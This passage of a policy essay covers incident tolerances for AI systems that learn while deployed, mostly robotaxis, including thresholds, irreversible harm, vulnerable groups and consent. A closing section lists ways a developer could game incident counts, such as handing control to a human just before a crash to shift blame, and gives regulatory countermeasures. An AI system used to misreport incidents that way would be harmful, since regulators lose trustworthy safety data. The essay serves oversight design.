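Kalra does not recommend releasing driverless cars when they are only 10% safer. She told RAND that a backlash against one crash could halt the industry and lead to more deaths than anything else, so the right threshold is probably between slightly better and nearly perfect. (RAND discloses that her husband co-founded a driverless-vehicle company and says that this did not influence the work.) A small average improvement can also hide a greater danger to some people, such as children near school buses.

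Many members of the public want a much larger improvement. ASIS's *Risks of the New Ride* describes a survey published in *Risk Analysis* whose respondents wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as conventional ones. That would mean three to five road deaths a year per 100,000 people worldwide, down from about 17.4. Liu, one of the researchers, was surprised because some regulators had suggested that twice as safe might be enough.

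People have reasonable grounds for asking this much. A passenger can't avoid a computer's mistake by driving more carefully, and most drivers believe they are safer than average, so a car that drove only as safely as the average person would seem less safe to them than their own driving. A large safety advantage is also easier to prove. In the prescribing trial, the two-error rule passed 98.6% of the systems that were ten times safer but only 54% of those that were twice as safe.

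The main reply is that people die while waiting for the better system. Survey answers about an imaginary car may also change once people have ridden in a real one. A regulator could meet much of the demand by requiring at least human-level safety at the start and several times that by the end of the learning period. This works only if the regulator is willing to withdraw a system that fails to improve.

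Others would not let a system learn by trial and error on people. This position rests on what HSE calls an equity-based criterion, which holds that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. On this view, a pedestrian's death is not acceptable merely because the data from it will save two people later.

Society already lets beginners learn on public roads, with an instructor and a test. A ban on learning would not stop incidents, because any released system will meet situations its developer did not foresee, and the same incidents will keep happening if the developer may not learn from them. The ban makes more sense if it covers only deliberate exploration, where a system tries an action on the public to see what happens. Developers could then still correct a system that had taken the action it rated best. This narrower rule seems right for cars and medicine, but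 it would not have prevented the school-bus violations, which came from an ordinary update.

### Harm that cannot be undone

So far the tolerance has covered only harmless or recoverable errors. For deaths, almost everyone would want a tolerance close to zero. But a learner with no outside information cannot guarantee that it will stay within that limit, so a regulator that demands no deaths and nothing else is relying on luck. If three of the learner's possible actions are deadly and only a death can reveal which, it must either cause three deaths or leave some of the dangers undiscovered.

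The demand becomes coherent if the regulator also requires a way to meet it. The system could have prior knowledge that rules out the deadly actions, a mentor who answers in time, or a harmless option to fall back on when it is unsure. A licence should state which of these the system relies on for each danger. It should also require more than one where possible, in line with the aviation rule on single failures. In Austin, one wrong "No" from a remote assistant was enough to send a car past a bus. If the car had also been designed to stay stopped while it detected flashing red lights, it would have passed the bus only after two mistakes.

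Deaths are too rare to show whether these protections work, so the regulator has to count the violations that could lead to one. Suppose that passing a stopped school bus seriously injures a child one time in 5,000, and the regulator will accept at most a 1% chance of such an injury during the whole learning period. The fleet can have 50 violations in that period, because 50/5,000 is 1%. If the regulator will accept only a 0.1% chance, the limit is 5. These limits depend on the estimated injury rate. If the true rate is one in 500, 50 violations carry nearly a 10% chance of a serious injury.

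This also changes what should happen after a death. Under an ordinary tolerance, one more error adds a little evidence about the error rate. Here, a death that the system caused means that a required protection failed or that nobody had foreseen the danger. The system should stop doing whatever led to the death until investigators know which. This pause is temporary, and it need not apply when the system didn't cause the death, such as when a speeding driver hits a parked robotaxi.

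### Who bears the incidents

A fleet can meet an overall injury tolerance while putting some groups at greater risk. Suppose human drivers injure 100 people a year in a city, 10 of them children, and a driverless fleet would injure 50, 20 of them children. The fleet would halve total injuries while doubling the risk to children. Some existing rules guard against this. Koessler and colleagues note that US oil and gas facilities face stricter thresholds near schools, hospitals and prisons. An AI tolerance could likewise include a separate limit for each vulnerable group, so that no group ends up worse off than before.

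Consent can justify some of the risk. Trial patients and driverless taxi passengers can agree to take part, but nobody can ask every pedestrian. The closest substitute is a public decision. In *Managing risks to the public*, the UK government tells officials to find out what worries people and why, as well as analysing costs and benefits. In Austin, the school district had asked Waymo to stay off the roads at school travel times, but Waymo kept driving. Whatever the right tolerance was, the company should not have set it over the objection of those responsible for the children.

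A developer should at least compensate people who are hurt while its system learns, because later users will benefit from what it learned. Paying them without requiring proof of fault would be fairer, since an injured pedestrian can hardly show which software update was to blame. But compensation can't replace a limit on the number of violations, because money can't make up for a death, and most violations injure nobody and so lead to no claim.

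### How to cheat the count

Once a company's permission to operate depends on its incident rate, the company has reasons to influence that rate. It can search less thoroughly for incidents or record a serious one as minor. It can add easy uses to lower the rate, or have the system hand control to a human a second before a crash and then blame the human. It can also claim that every software update is a new system with a new allowance for incidents.

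Most of these tricks work only if the company controls the definitions, so the regulator should set the definitions before the trial. The total should carry over from one update to the next unless the regulator agrees to restart it. An incident within, say, thirty seconds of a handover should count against the system.

Missed incidents are harder to deal with, but a second source can help estimate how many there are. Suppose a company reports 20 school-bus violations and the cameras on the buses record 15, with 10 on both lists. The company found two-thirds of the violations that the cameras recorded. If it found the same share of all violations, the true total is about 30. The regulator can then compare 30 with the tolerance instead of 20, so the company gains nothing by searching less thoroughly.

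The estimate assumes that the two sources miss violations independently. If both tend to miss them on dark mornings, the true total is higher than 30. Many AI systems also have no equivalent of the cameras. A patient may never learn that a prescription was wrong, and a website's owner may not notice what an AI agent did there. For those systems, the regulator would have to pay for its own random checks before it could tell with much confidence whether a system was within its tolerance.
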